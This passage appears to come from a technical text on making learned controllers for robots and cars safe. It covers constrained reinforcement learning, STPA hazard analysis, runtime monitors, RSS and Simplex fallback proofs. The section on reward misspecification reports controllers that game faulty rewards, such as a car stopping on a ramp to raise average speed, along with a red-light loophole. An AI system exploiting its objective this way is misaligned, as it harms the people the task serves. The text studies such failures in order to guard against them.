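Some of this loss is unavoidable. A robot rewarded for speed has to give up reward to obey a speed limit. But on several tasks another method earned far more than PPO-Lagrangian within the same limit, so part of the loss comes from the algorithm. Tuning also matters. When Tomilin and colleagues made each training update more cautious on the easiest block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81 and its cost stayed at the limit.

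In the last row of the table, every method that met the safety limit earned almost no reward, so a high safety percentage can come from a controller that does little of the task. More surprisingly, the best constrained controller in the first row earned more than twice as much reward as the one trained on reward alone. The harder levels of that task add solid obstacles that block the robot, so avoiding them may also save time.

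When there is room to go around hazards, a controller can avoid most of them with little loss of reward. In an episode that Tomilin and colleagues illustrate from the easiest version of the goal task, reward-only PPO cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained controller steered around most of the hazards and reached 31. The constrained controller was trained with CRPO rather than PPO-Lagrangian. CRPO improves the reward while the cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise. Averaged over all test episodes, this controller earned 9% less reward than PPO and had a quarter of its cost.

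The robots normally sense their surroundings through lidar and position readings. When they used camera images instead, none of the four methods tested, including PPO without a safety limit, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and met the safety limit less reliably.

In the other experiment, controllers trained for performance first and under the safety limit afterwards. On the hardest robot-arm task, all but one method ended above the limit, although the same procedure helped on the task with hazard zones. A developer can't assume that extra training will make a fast controller safe.

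### What a limit on average cost permits

Suppose a severe collision has a cost of 1,000 and a controller causes one in every 40 episodes, with no violations in the other 39. Its average cost per episode is 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25, which exactly meets the CRAX limit. In general, if a severe event has cost S, an average-cost limit of d allows it with probability up to d/S per episode.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the expected total cost can be the same for rare severe violations as for frequent mild ones. They illustrate a related problem with two paths along the edge of a forbidden zone, which have similar total costs even though one has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other at most three. They consider the long stay more harmful than a few brief crossings, and they propose measuring the longest unbroken run of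 unsafe steps as a share of the episode.

One of the algorithms they tested limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes, rather than of all episodes. In the collision example above, this average is 50, so the controller would fail a limit of 25. It would pass if it caused a collision only once in 80 episodes. Focusing more strictly on the worst episodes lowers the permitted collision rate, but not to zero.

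An average can also hide poor safety in one kind of situation. Tomilin and colleagues formally require the limit to hold from every starting state, but their test averages the cost over 128 episodes. A car could pass such a test despite a high accident rate at one type of crossing if it drove well everywhere else.

### Training for zero violations

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive limit is the wrong goal when any violation is catastrophic. They require the probability of a violation to be zero. This is the same as setting the limit d to 0, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if violations practically never occur.

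The multiplier method works poorly with this limit. The measured cost can never be below zero, so λ can rise but never fall. If λ starts low, the controller may remain unsafe for a long time, and if λ rises too high, it stays too high.

Another established method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), reduces the cost as fast as possible whenever the controller exceeds the limit. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which this steers the controller away from the best policy. One action leads to a state that brings a reward, but a wrong choice there causes a violation. The best policy is to enter that state and make the safe choice. But early in training the controller sometimes chooses wrongly, so avoiding the state always looks like the quickest way to cut the cost, and CPO never makes the controller more likely to enter it.

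Their own method requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update (75% in the main experiments) and leaves the rest of the update free to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in problems with finitely many states if a zero-cost policy exists. The proof does not cover the practical version, which relies on estimates.

Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten existing methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, an older benchmark on which CRAX partly builds. Every existing method had a safety limit of zero. On three of the tasks, at least 98% of the new method's episodes were free of violations. On the two hardest, which involved driving to goals among many hazards, the figures were 68% and 66%, compared with 47% and 45% for PPO-Lagrangian. The safest method on these two tasks reached 88% and 89%, so even with a limit of zero it broke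 a rule in more than one episode in ten. Its average reward was also negative, which made it of little use for the task itself.

Loosening the limit to 15 did not help much either. On the easier tasks, the existing methods used the extra allowance and became much less safe, with little gain in reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations that remain under a zero limit partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which again reflect the problem of rare events. They recommend combining their method with safeguards that operate after deployment, as a runtime monitor does.

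### When more capable controllers do worse

A safety limit constrains only the behavior that the cost function measures. If the objective measures the wrong thing, a more capable controller may exploit the error more effectively. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained controllers on them, and scored the results with a separate "true" reward. To vary capability, they changed the number of network parameters by factors of 100 to 10,000.

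In one traffic setting, the controller drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, while the faulty one favours a high average speed. Smaller networks merged and slightly slowed the cars behind. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed and the average speed rose. The stopped car never reached its destination, and the average commute became much longer.

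With five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as controllers became more capable. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly because the larger networks adopted a different strategy, so tests on a small controller would have given little warning.

Pan and colleagues also increased capability in other ways. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task. Longer training in the Atari game first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

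The count of five depends on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and this counts as a failure only because the treatment cost more. In the pandemic task, larger networks kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low but lost points for the political damage of acting early. The other three failures were in traffic tasks, where the true reward measured commute times and acceleration rather than injuries. In the remaining four cases, greater capability did not cause this kind of failure.

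Comparing the faulty reward with the true one beforehand would not reliably have revealed the problem, because the two rose and fell together in most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, though not in the merging task. They also tried to identify bad controllers by comparing each controller's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one, but each of their three detectors performed close to chance on at least one task.

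Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current driving systems, but the red-light loophole that Sisask and colleagues found in 2026 is similar. They trained two networks of similar size but different design with the same reward. On one CARLA benchmark, the first completed 56% of its routes on average and the second 84%. The second also had fewer collisions and left the road less often, but its red-light violation rate was nearly twice as high (2.20 against 1.18), and the two networks' overall driving scores were almost equal.

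The comparison is only suggestive, because most of the second network's violations came from the mismatch with CARLA's criteria rather than from the loophole. Greater capability also does not always make a loophole worse. Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger, and it hardly ever ran a red light.

### Safe driving from the objective alone

The self-play system Gigaflow is the strongest evidence that a good objective and enough practice can produce safe driving without a separate monitor. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that training a controller among copies of itself helps because the surrounding traffic improves along with the controller, creating harder situations that nobody has to design.

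Sisask and colleagues list Gigaflow's scores next to their own. Gigaflow scored 93 out of 100 on the CARLA benchmark mentioned above and hit no pedestrians. It collided in 0.43% of simulated scenes built from recordings of real traffic, compared with 0.61% when the simulator replayed the human driver's recorded path. Some of these collisions must be artefacts, since people do not crash in one of every 160 short recordings. Sisask and colleagues found that a fifth of their own controller's failures on this test came from vehicles that appeared in front of or inside the car.

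Gigaflow's 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents also compare well with human records. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km for those in San Francisco. Gigaflow's distance is almost four times the national figure, even though its incidents include minor contacts that nobody would report to the police. But the other cars in that test were copies of the same controller, while human drivers share the road with people they don't know.

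Self-play may not be essential to these results. Jaeger and colleagues trained a controller without it, using the simple route-completion reward described earlier. Their controller scored 93.1 on nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded drives, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8. It learned from a thousandth as much data, but training took a similar amount of computation because Gigaflow's simulator is faster. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a controller trained in traffic with up to ten copies of itself to one trained as the only learning car, and self-play had no consistent advantage. The common factor is a workable reward and a very large amount of simulated trial and error.

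### Imitation in rare situations

Controllers trained by imitation lack this experience of their own mistakes. They also tend to copy average behaviour. If training minimises the expected squared difference between the network's steering angle a and the human's angle x, E[(a − x)²], the best single output is the mean, a = E[x]. Suppose half the recorded drivers steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 10 degrees right. The mean is zero, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. On ordinary road, where people steer alike, the mean works well.

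A controller trained by imitation also has few examples to copy once it strays into a position that human drivers rarely occupy, such as very close to the edge of the road. A controller trained by self-play is likely to reach such positions often early in training, and it then learns from the reward which corrections work.

### How far the self-play results carry over

On real roads, a self-play controller has to deal with human drivers it did not train with. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that controllers that maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. It proposes adding a reward, supplied by a separate model, for human-like driving.

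Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which two copies of their controller approached a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the controller, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars had apparently learned to decide which went first by watching each other's movements and ignoring the markings.

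This works between copies of the same controller but is risky with other drivers. In CARLA, where different software drives the other cars, Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, in 24% the car stopped to give way but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Across three CARLA benchmarks, the controller collided with vehicles 15 times, twice because it did not give way at a four-way stop.

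Perception is the other large gap, since Gigaflow, like the controller from Tartu, received the exact positions of other road users in the CARLA tests. *Pictura* (2026) moves closer to a real car by training a self-play controller on simulated camera views for 50 billion steps. Its measures of driving quality, which include at-fault collisions, road departures and red-light violations, cover only vehicles, so they don't show how safely the controller drives around pedestrians.

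## How a hazard becomes an alarm condition

Even the safest controllers described so far sometimes break a rule or hit something. To catch these cases, a monitor needs a condition that a computer can check many times a second. "The car is closer to the pedestrian than its stopping distance" would work, provided the car can measure the distance and has data on how well it can brake. A rule such as "Do not endanger pedestrians" is too vague to check.

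### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers can derive alarm conditions with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding how a machine could cause harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts it with older methods, in which engineers divide a machine into components and examine how each could fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as specified. This suits learned controllers, which can cause harm without malfunctioning.

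One of their examples involves a badly chosen safety condition. An aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after touchdown, until signs such as wheel speed and weight on the wheels showed that it had landed. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water and the software did not register the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

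STPA has four steps:

1. Engineers list the losses that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, such as a death. They then list the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, so "the car is too close to a pedestrian to stop" becomes "the car must stay far enough from pedestrians to stop".
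2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which controller commands what and what feedback it receives.
3. They go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. A command can be missing when the system needs it, present when it does harm, badly timed, or too short or too long. Reversing each unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller.
4. They look for causes. A controller may have a flawed control algorithm or wrong information about the world, or something may prevent the machine from carrying out a correct command.

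In STPA, "hazard" has a narrower meaning than "operational hazard." When a pedestrian is on the road, the STPA hazard is the car's distance from the pedestrian, because the designers can control that distance but not the car's surroundings, which include the pedestrian.

The analysis assumes the worst case, so engineers list an unsafe command even if a backup exists, because the backup may fail. They can also treat a monitor with a fallback as another controller and ask when its braking would be missing, late or harmful.

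### From the analysis to monitors at several levels

Gautham and colleagues applied STPA to a simulated emergency braking system and turned the results into runtime monitors. The system combines radar and camera data to estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead, which may be a car or a pedestrian. It then sets the braking force and sends a status signal to a separate speed controller, which should release the throttle.

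One line of their analysis runs from a loss to a condition that a monitor can check:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | Somebody dies or is injured in a collision |
| Hazard | The distance to a vehicle or pedestrian is unsafe |
| Unsafe control action | The system brakes late, when the object is already too close |
| Cause | Distance and speed data reach the braking controller late |
| Component constraint | Data must arrive with an acceptable delay |
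| Monitored condition | The interval between successive data packets stays below a set limit |

Gautham and colleagues place monitors where the causes of a hazard arise. Data monitors check the values from sensors and other inputs, network monitors check the timing and integrity of messages, and functional monitors check whether a controller's outputs fit its inputs. One functional monitor checks that the throttle is off whenever the status signal indicates braking. Another checks that the signal indicates braking whenever the car is decelerating hard.

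In one simulated test of the arrangement, an injected fault corrupted the status signal, so the speed controller kept applying the throttle while the brakes were on. The gap to the object shrank to 1.9 metres, although the car needed at least 2.4. The functional monitor at the braking controller detected the mismatch well before that. The monitor at the speed controller raised no alarm because that controller was responding correctly to a false signal, and neither did the network monitor, because the messages arrived normally.

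In another simulation, an attacker injected sporadic messages into the car's internal network, which delayed the distance and speed data. The network monitor detected this much earlier than the functional monitor at the braking controller, which reacted only once the delay had affected the braking. Gautham and colleagues simulated both faults in one simplified model and chose them with the help of the same analysis that produced the monitors. The results show why a monitor's placement matters, but not what share of real faults such monitors would catch.

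Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it does not specify the condition to avoid. "Unsafe distance" therefore needs a figure. The analysis does not provide one, so it has to come from physics.

### A pedestrian ahead

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the car's path. The earlier stopping-distance calculation works for any speed v, delay t between alarm and braking, and constant deceleration a:

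D = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, this gives:

| Speed | Deceleration | Distance during delay | Distance while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m/s² | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 21 m |
| 30 km/h | 7 m/s² | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 9 m |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 6.9 m | 24.1 m | 31 m |

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the measured distance d ≤ D, which leaves no margin for error. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 metres, the car is still moving at √(2 × 7 × 2) ≈ 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h, when it reaches the pedestrian. Overestimating grip can be worse. If the monitor assumes the car can brake at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h but the road allows only 4 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

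A safer rule adds a margin m for the largest expected distance error and uses the lowest deceleration that the road might allow:

raise an alarm when d ≤ v·t + v²/(2·a_min) + m

At 50 km/h, with a_min = 4 m/s² and m = 2 metres, the alarm comes at 33 metres. Other errors can make the alarm late. On a dry road at that speed, underestimating the speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated stopping distance by about 2.5 metres, and a monitor that checks only every tenth of a second may react 1.4 metres late. The remaining examples ignore both errors.

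This caution causes more false alarms. On a dry road, an alarm at 23 metres would be enough, so the cautious rule intervenes about three-quarters of a second early. In that time the learned controller might have braked by itself, or the pedestrian might have left the road. A monitor that could estimate the road's grip would need to be this cautious only on slippery roads.

The rule must also exclude pedestrians who are not in the way, or the car would brake for everybody on the pavement. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead is already within the stopping distance of a car travelling at 50 km/h, so the alarm is correct but too late to prevent a collision. Even with perfect measurements, the car could stop within 15 metres on a dry road only if it passed the van at about 41 km/h or less. The designer therefore needs a second condition that limits speed wherever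 something blocks the view.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about measured quantities that change over time. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a software library that generates monitors from such rules, including for robots. In STL, the pedestrian rule can take this form:

G( y < w → d > D + m )

- G, read "globally", means that the part in brackets holds at every moment.
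- y is the pedestrian's sideways distance from the car's path, and w is the clearance the car should leave.
- The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too".
- d is the distance ahead to the pedestrian, D is the stopping distance at the current speed, and m is the margin.

An ordinary check of this rule returns true or false. STL can also return a robustness value, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if the car has broken it. Its magnitude grows as the measurements get further from the boundary between the two. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, credit Fainekos and Pappas with introducing the idea into temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*.

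The distance part of the rule, d > D + m, has the robustness value d − (D + m) at each moment. On a dry road at 50 km/h, D + m is about 23 metres. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead gives a value of +7, and one 20 metres ahead gives −3. Over a whole drive, G takes the lowest value, so a single close approach determines the result.

Donzé and colleagues prove that a rule that holds with a robustness of 7 also holds for any record that differs from the measured one by less than 7 at every moment. In this example, the pedestrian is actually beyond D + m if the combined error in d and D is below 7 metres. Setting m to 2 metres is therefore the same as leaving m out of the rule and raising the alarm when robustness falls to 2.

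A rule with several parts needs a way to combine their values. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. The rule "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the whole pedestrian rule has the value

max( y − w, d − (D + m) )

Suppose w is 1 metre and a pedestrian is on the pavement, 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. The value is max(2, −8) = 2, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the pedestrian steps to within half a metre of the car's path, the value drops to max(−0.5, −8) = −0.5. The alarm is correct, but the value makes the violation look slight because it measures only the half metre the pedestrian would have to move aside to satisfy the rule. The car is 8 metres too close to stop with the required margin.

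Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a variant of STL that deals with this by labelling each quantity as an input or an output. If the designer labels the pedestrian's sideways position as an input, the calculation holds it fixed and returns −8. The sign is enough for a monitor that only raises alarms, but one that chooses between gentle and full braking should use the −8.

G also refers to the future, which a running monitor cannot observe. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend operators that refer to the past instead, such as H ("historically"), which means that a condition has held at every moment so far.

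The choice of rule also determines whether the alarm leaves time to act. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) raises this concern about monitors built from temporal logic. If the rule were "never touch a pedestrian", a monitor that waited for a violation would raise its alarm at impact. With a rule based on stopping distance, the monitor raises its alarm while braking can still prevent the collision.

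### Time-to-collision

Many driving systems use time-to-collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and direction:

TTC = distance ÷ closing speed

A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian 21 metres ahead has a TTC of 1.5 seconds. Calculating TTC doesn't require an estimate of road grip, but the right alarm threshold depends on both grip and speed. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed v gives the minimum TTC at which the car can still stop, t + v/(2a). With a delay t of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration a of 7 m/s², that minimum is 1.1 seconds at 30 km/h, 1.5 at 50 and 2.1 at 80. A fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds would therefore trigger the alarm earlier than necessary at 30 km/h and too late at 80. On the slippery surface, the car would need 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

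The braking system that Gautham and colleagues studied compares TTC with the car's stopping time, v/a, which rises with speed. One of their functional monitors requires the car to be slowing down whenever TTC is shorter than the stopping time. At 50 km/h on a dry road, this condition takes effect 28 metres from a stationary pedestrian, and the car needs 21 metres to stop. This margin shrinks at lower speeds, and with a half-second delay the condition takes effect too late below about 25 km/h.

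Time to collision (TTC) can be misleading in traffic. If a car follows another at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite, even when the gap is 2 metres and the car in front could brake at any moment.

### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allows for that possibility. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. They define a following distance as safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car accelerates until it reacts. The minimum safe distance is

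d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·a_brake) − v_f²/(2·a_front)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a_acc is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least a_brake, and the front car brakes at no more than a_front.

For two cars at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_acc = 2 m/s², a_brake = 7 m/s² and a_front = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 23.0 − 12.1 ≈ 11 metres. An RSS monitor would raise an alarm at any smaller gap, even though TTC is infinite.

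If the object ahead is a stationary pedestrian, v_f is zero and the distance becomes 23 metres. Setting a_acc to zero as well gives 21 metres, the same as the stopping-distance rule. The acceleration term is useful in a monitor because the learned controller may be speeding up when the alarm goes off.

RSS also specifies how the car must respond once the gap becomes too small. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate at more than a_acc. It must then brake at a_brake or harder until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) turned the part of RSS that covers motion along the road into a formal model and derived monitors from it. These monitors check whether a simulated car's behavior matches the model's assumptions.

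These assumptions limit what RSS offers. It is meant to keep a car from ever causing an accident, but it can't keep the car out of every accident, because a car hemmed in on a busy highway cannot stop others from hitting it. The formula also fails if the front car brakes harder than a_front. Raising a_front makes that less likely, but with an infinite a_front the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as standing still, and traffic could no longer flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values and allow different ones for wet or icy roads.

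### A camera that stops updating

The same analysis can produce a requirement for a system hazard. Suppose the car's only forward camera freezes while the road is clear. The controller keeps acting on the last image and does not brake when a pedestrian steps out. The loss and the unsafe control action are the same as in the pedestrian example, but the cause is different. Leveson and Thomas list this cause as feedback that arrives late or never.

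The first part of the requirement states what the monitor must detect. Gautham and colleagues' limit on the interval between packets is a useful pattern, but it would miss a frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture on time. The requirement should therefore refer to the age of the newest real image. It does not need to specify how the monitor determines that age, and Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution at this stage.

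The second part is a time limit, for which the handbook's examples often use a placeholder. An actual limit can be calculated from the stopping distance. Suppose the system can reliably detect a pedestrian 40 metres away and the car is travelling at 50 km/h on the slippery surface. The car needs 33 metres to stop, including the margin for distance errors, which leaves 7 metres, or half a second of travel. At 30 km/h, the same calculation allows about three seconds. A designer who wants one limit for all speeds up to 50 km/h could choose 0.3 seconds, which leaves a small reserve.

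The third part is the response. The complete requirement could read: "While the car is moving at up to 50 km/h, the monitor must raise an alarm if the newest camera image is more than 0.3 seconds old. The fallback controller must start braking within 0.5 seconds of the alarm and bring the car to a stop without using the camera." A car with a second working camera might only need to slow down. On a fast road, where an unexpected stop is itself dangerous, the designer would have to repeat the analysis.

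In STL, the timing of the response becomes

G( age > 0.3 → F[0, 0.5] braking )

where F[0, 0.5] means "at some moment within the next 0.5 seconds". A monitor cannot judge this at once. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a conversion that waits until the deadline has passed and then looks back, in this case to check whether braking began within half a second of the image becoming too old. The converted rule can reveal that the fallback failed to respond, but the original alarm must depend only on the age of the image, because waiting would use up the time needed to brake.

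### Hazards left out of the analysis

If engineers overlook a hazard, they write no condition for it, and the monitor raises no alarm when it occurs. Leveson and Thomas describe how this kind of gap destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Engineers expected the sensors on its legs to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A monitor built from the same requirements would also have missed the error.

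STPA includes some checks for omissions. If engineers find an unsafe control action that matches none of their hazards, they have probably missed a hazard. Leveson and Thomas also recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, since gaps are harder to notice in a long list. They argue that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but engineers still have to think of the situations in which each type would be dangerous, and no such proof covers those situations.

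Leveson and Thomas, who promote STPA, report that in comparisons with older methods it found every cause those methods found and many more. This does not show that STPA finds every cause. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists goals for a more formal version of the fourth step, including a way to review whether the scenarios are complete and to find gaps.

The wording of an entry can also hide a hazard. The handbook tells engineers to describe the actual situation in which a command is unsafe, regardless of what the controller has inferred. Gautham and colleagues' first unsafe control action is a failure to brake when an object is approaching and the braking system "detects an imminent collision". This leaves out a pedestrian whom the system does not detect. Their published list is partial, so a fuller analysis might include that case. But it would not necessarily violate any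 of the monitored conditions they describe. The messages could arrive on time, the status signal could match the braking, and the TTC could refer to a more distant car.

The stopping-distance rule has the same weakness, because it has no value for d unless a pedestrian is detected. If the monitor takes its distances from the same learned perception network as the controller, one missed detection can cause both to fail. An engineer who identifies this cause in the fourth step can require a separate source of distance measurements, such as radar.

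## What can be proved about switching to a fallback controller

A stopping-distance rule determines when the monitor switches to the fallback controller, but switching may not prevent an accident. For some machines, engineers can prove that it will, and the proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, so its value on the road depends on how well the model's assumptions hold there.

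### The original Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is older than today's learned controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. Engineers at the time protected such systems by running copies of a program on several computers and using the majority's output. But all the copies contain the same design errors, and voting also makes upgrades difficult, because the old copies outvote an upgraded minority and a new bug in an upgraded majority can determine the output.

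Simplex lets the programs differ and instead checks the machine's behaviour against a set of safety requirements. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a controller for an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless something keeps balancing it. They invited audiences to rewrite the software while it ran, and they report that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that engineers often cannot tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but they can check whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine afterwards. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of this principle. Its main flight software is new and complex, while its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been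 in service for more than 25 years. The main software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle.

Researchers still build on the Simplex design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose neural networks.

### The safety argument

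Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and let u be the action it takes. The model gives the state one step later:

x_next = f(x, u, w)

Here w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement. The designer doesn't know w in advance but assumes it lies in a known set W.

Let R be the set of recoverable states. From any state in R, the fallback controller can prevent an accident for as long as it stays in control, whatever disturbances from W occur. So no state in R is itself an accident. If the fallback acts for one step from a state in R, the next state is also in R, because a fallback that can keep the machine safe from now on can still do so one step later.

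At each step, the monitor allows the learned controller's action u only if f(x, u, w) is in R for every w in W. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

The proof is by induction:

1. The machine starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some step. If the monitor allows the learned action, the rule guarantees that the next state is in R. If the monitor switches, the fallback keeps the next state in R.
3. The machine is therefore in R at every step, and no state in R is an accident.

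*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-step prediction of this kind for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement 2 metres wide. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose the fallback reduces the robot's sideways distance from the path by 20% at each step, and bumps can push the robot sideways by up to 0.1 metres per step. If the robot starts at the edge of the pavement, 1 metre from the path, it will be at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 metres away after one step, so every position on the pavement is recoverable.

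Suppose the robot is at 0.7 metres and the learned controller proposes moving another 0.25 metres outwards. With the worst bump, the robot would end up at 1.05 metres, so the monitor switches to the fallback, which brings it to at most 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.66 metres.

Jäger and colleagues also make the fallback keep control for a minimum time, to prevent the rapid switching described earlier. The safety proof doesn't depend on this delay, because every action the monitor allows leads to a recoverable state.

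The proof depends on the learned controller only through the action it proposes, so a faulty reward or a gap in training cannot invalidate the result. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller, and that the verification doesn't get harder as that controller grows more complex.

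### What the proof assumes

Each assumption can fail, as the pavement robot shows.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The machine starts in a recoverable state | Somebody switches the robot on when it is already over the kerb |
| The model is correct | On wet leaves, the fallback reduces the distance by only 5% per step, so the robot can reach 1.05 metres from the edge |
| Disturbances stay within W | A passer-by pushes the robot 0.3 metres |
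| Measurements are accurate | The robot is at 0.7 metres but measures 0.6, so the monitor allows the 0.25-metre move |
| Measurements and checks arrive on time | The monitor checks an old position, or the learned action takes effect before the check finishes |
| The fallback works | A crash of the learned software also disables the fallback, or the steering motor fails |
| The definition of an accident is complete | The robot stays on the pavement and hits a pedestrian there |

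Designers can protect against small errors by adding margins. If the measured position may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the monitor can require the next state to be recoverable from every position within 0.1 metres of the measured one. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the model, with possible differences between the model and the machine included as explicit uncertainties.

Wider margins leave less room for the learned controller, and eventually none. In the example, the whole pavement is recoverable as long as the bumps don't exceed 0.2 metres. With larger bumps, no position is recoverable, because repeated pushes in the same direction can drive the robot off the pavement even if the fallback is in control from the start. Similarly, if a car's designer assumes that a pedestrian might step out from anywhere at any speed, the car is never in a recoverable state while moving,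 so W has to exclude some behaviour that people are physically capable of.

Margins help less when the machine breaks. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha's *RSimplex* warns that physical failures can change how a machine responds, so a Simplex design that worked before may no longer work. A brake fault, for example, affects both the accuracy of the model and the performance of the fallback. The basic proof covers any error in the learned software, but it covers a physical fault only if the designer included that fault in the analysis.

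Timing errors can also use up the margin. Sha and colleagues describe a version with three computers, where two monitor the one in control. They state that once the monitors detect a problem, they replace the misbehaving computer within twice the longest sampling period. If that period is 0.05 seconds, a car at 15 metres per second would travel up to 1.5 metres before the replacement, and the set R has to allow for this. They also suggest giving the safety software a higher priority on the processor, so that a faulty program cannot take the computing time the safety software needs.

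### How engineers find the recoverable states

A state can satisfy the safety requirement and still be unrecoverable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some controller could keep the machine safe. The recoverable set for a particular fallback is usually smaller. For example, if the fallback can only brake, its recoverable set excludes states in which the car would have to swerve to avoid an accident. A better fallback has a larger recoverable set, so the monitor can intervene later.

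One way to compute a recoverable set in advance is to use a Lyapunov function V(x), whose value decreases as the fallback brings the machine back to normal. If V never increases under the fallback, a machine that starts with V at or below some level c stays at or below it. Engineers choose the highest c for which the region V ≤ c contains no accident states. Jäger and colleagues caution that such a function can be hard to find and that the resulting region is often smaller than the true recoverable set. Using a smaller region is safe, but it makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary.

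If a machine's equations and safety limits are linear, engineers can obtain both the fallback controller and the switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem, according to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). There is no direct method for nonlinear machines.

Another approach is reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a machine could reach from a given starting set. If the pavement robot is between 0.6 and 0.7 metres from its path, one step of the fallback takes it to between 0.38 and 0.66 metres, and a second step to between 0.20 and 0.63. For machines with many variables, the exact set quickly becomes too complicated, so programs enclose it in a simpler, larger shape. If the shape left out any reachable states, the calculation could miss an accident.

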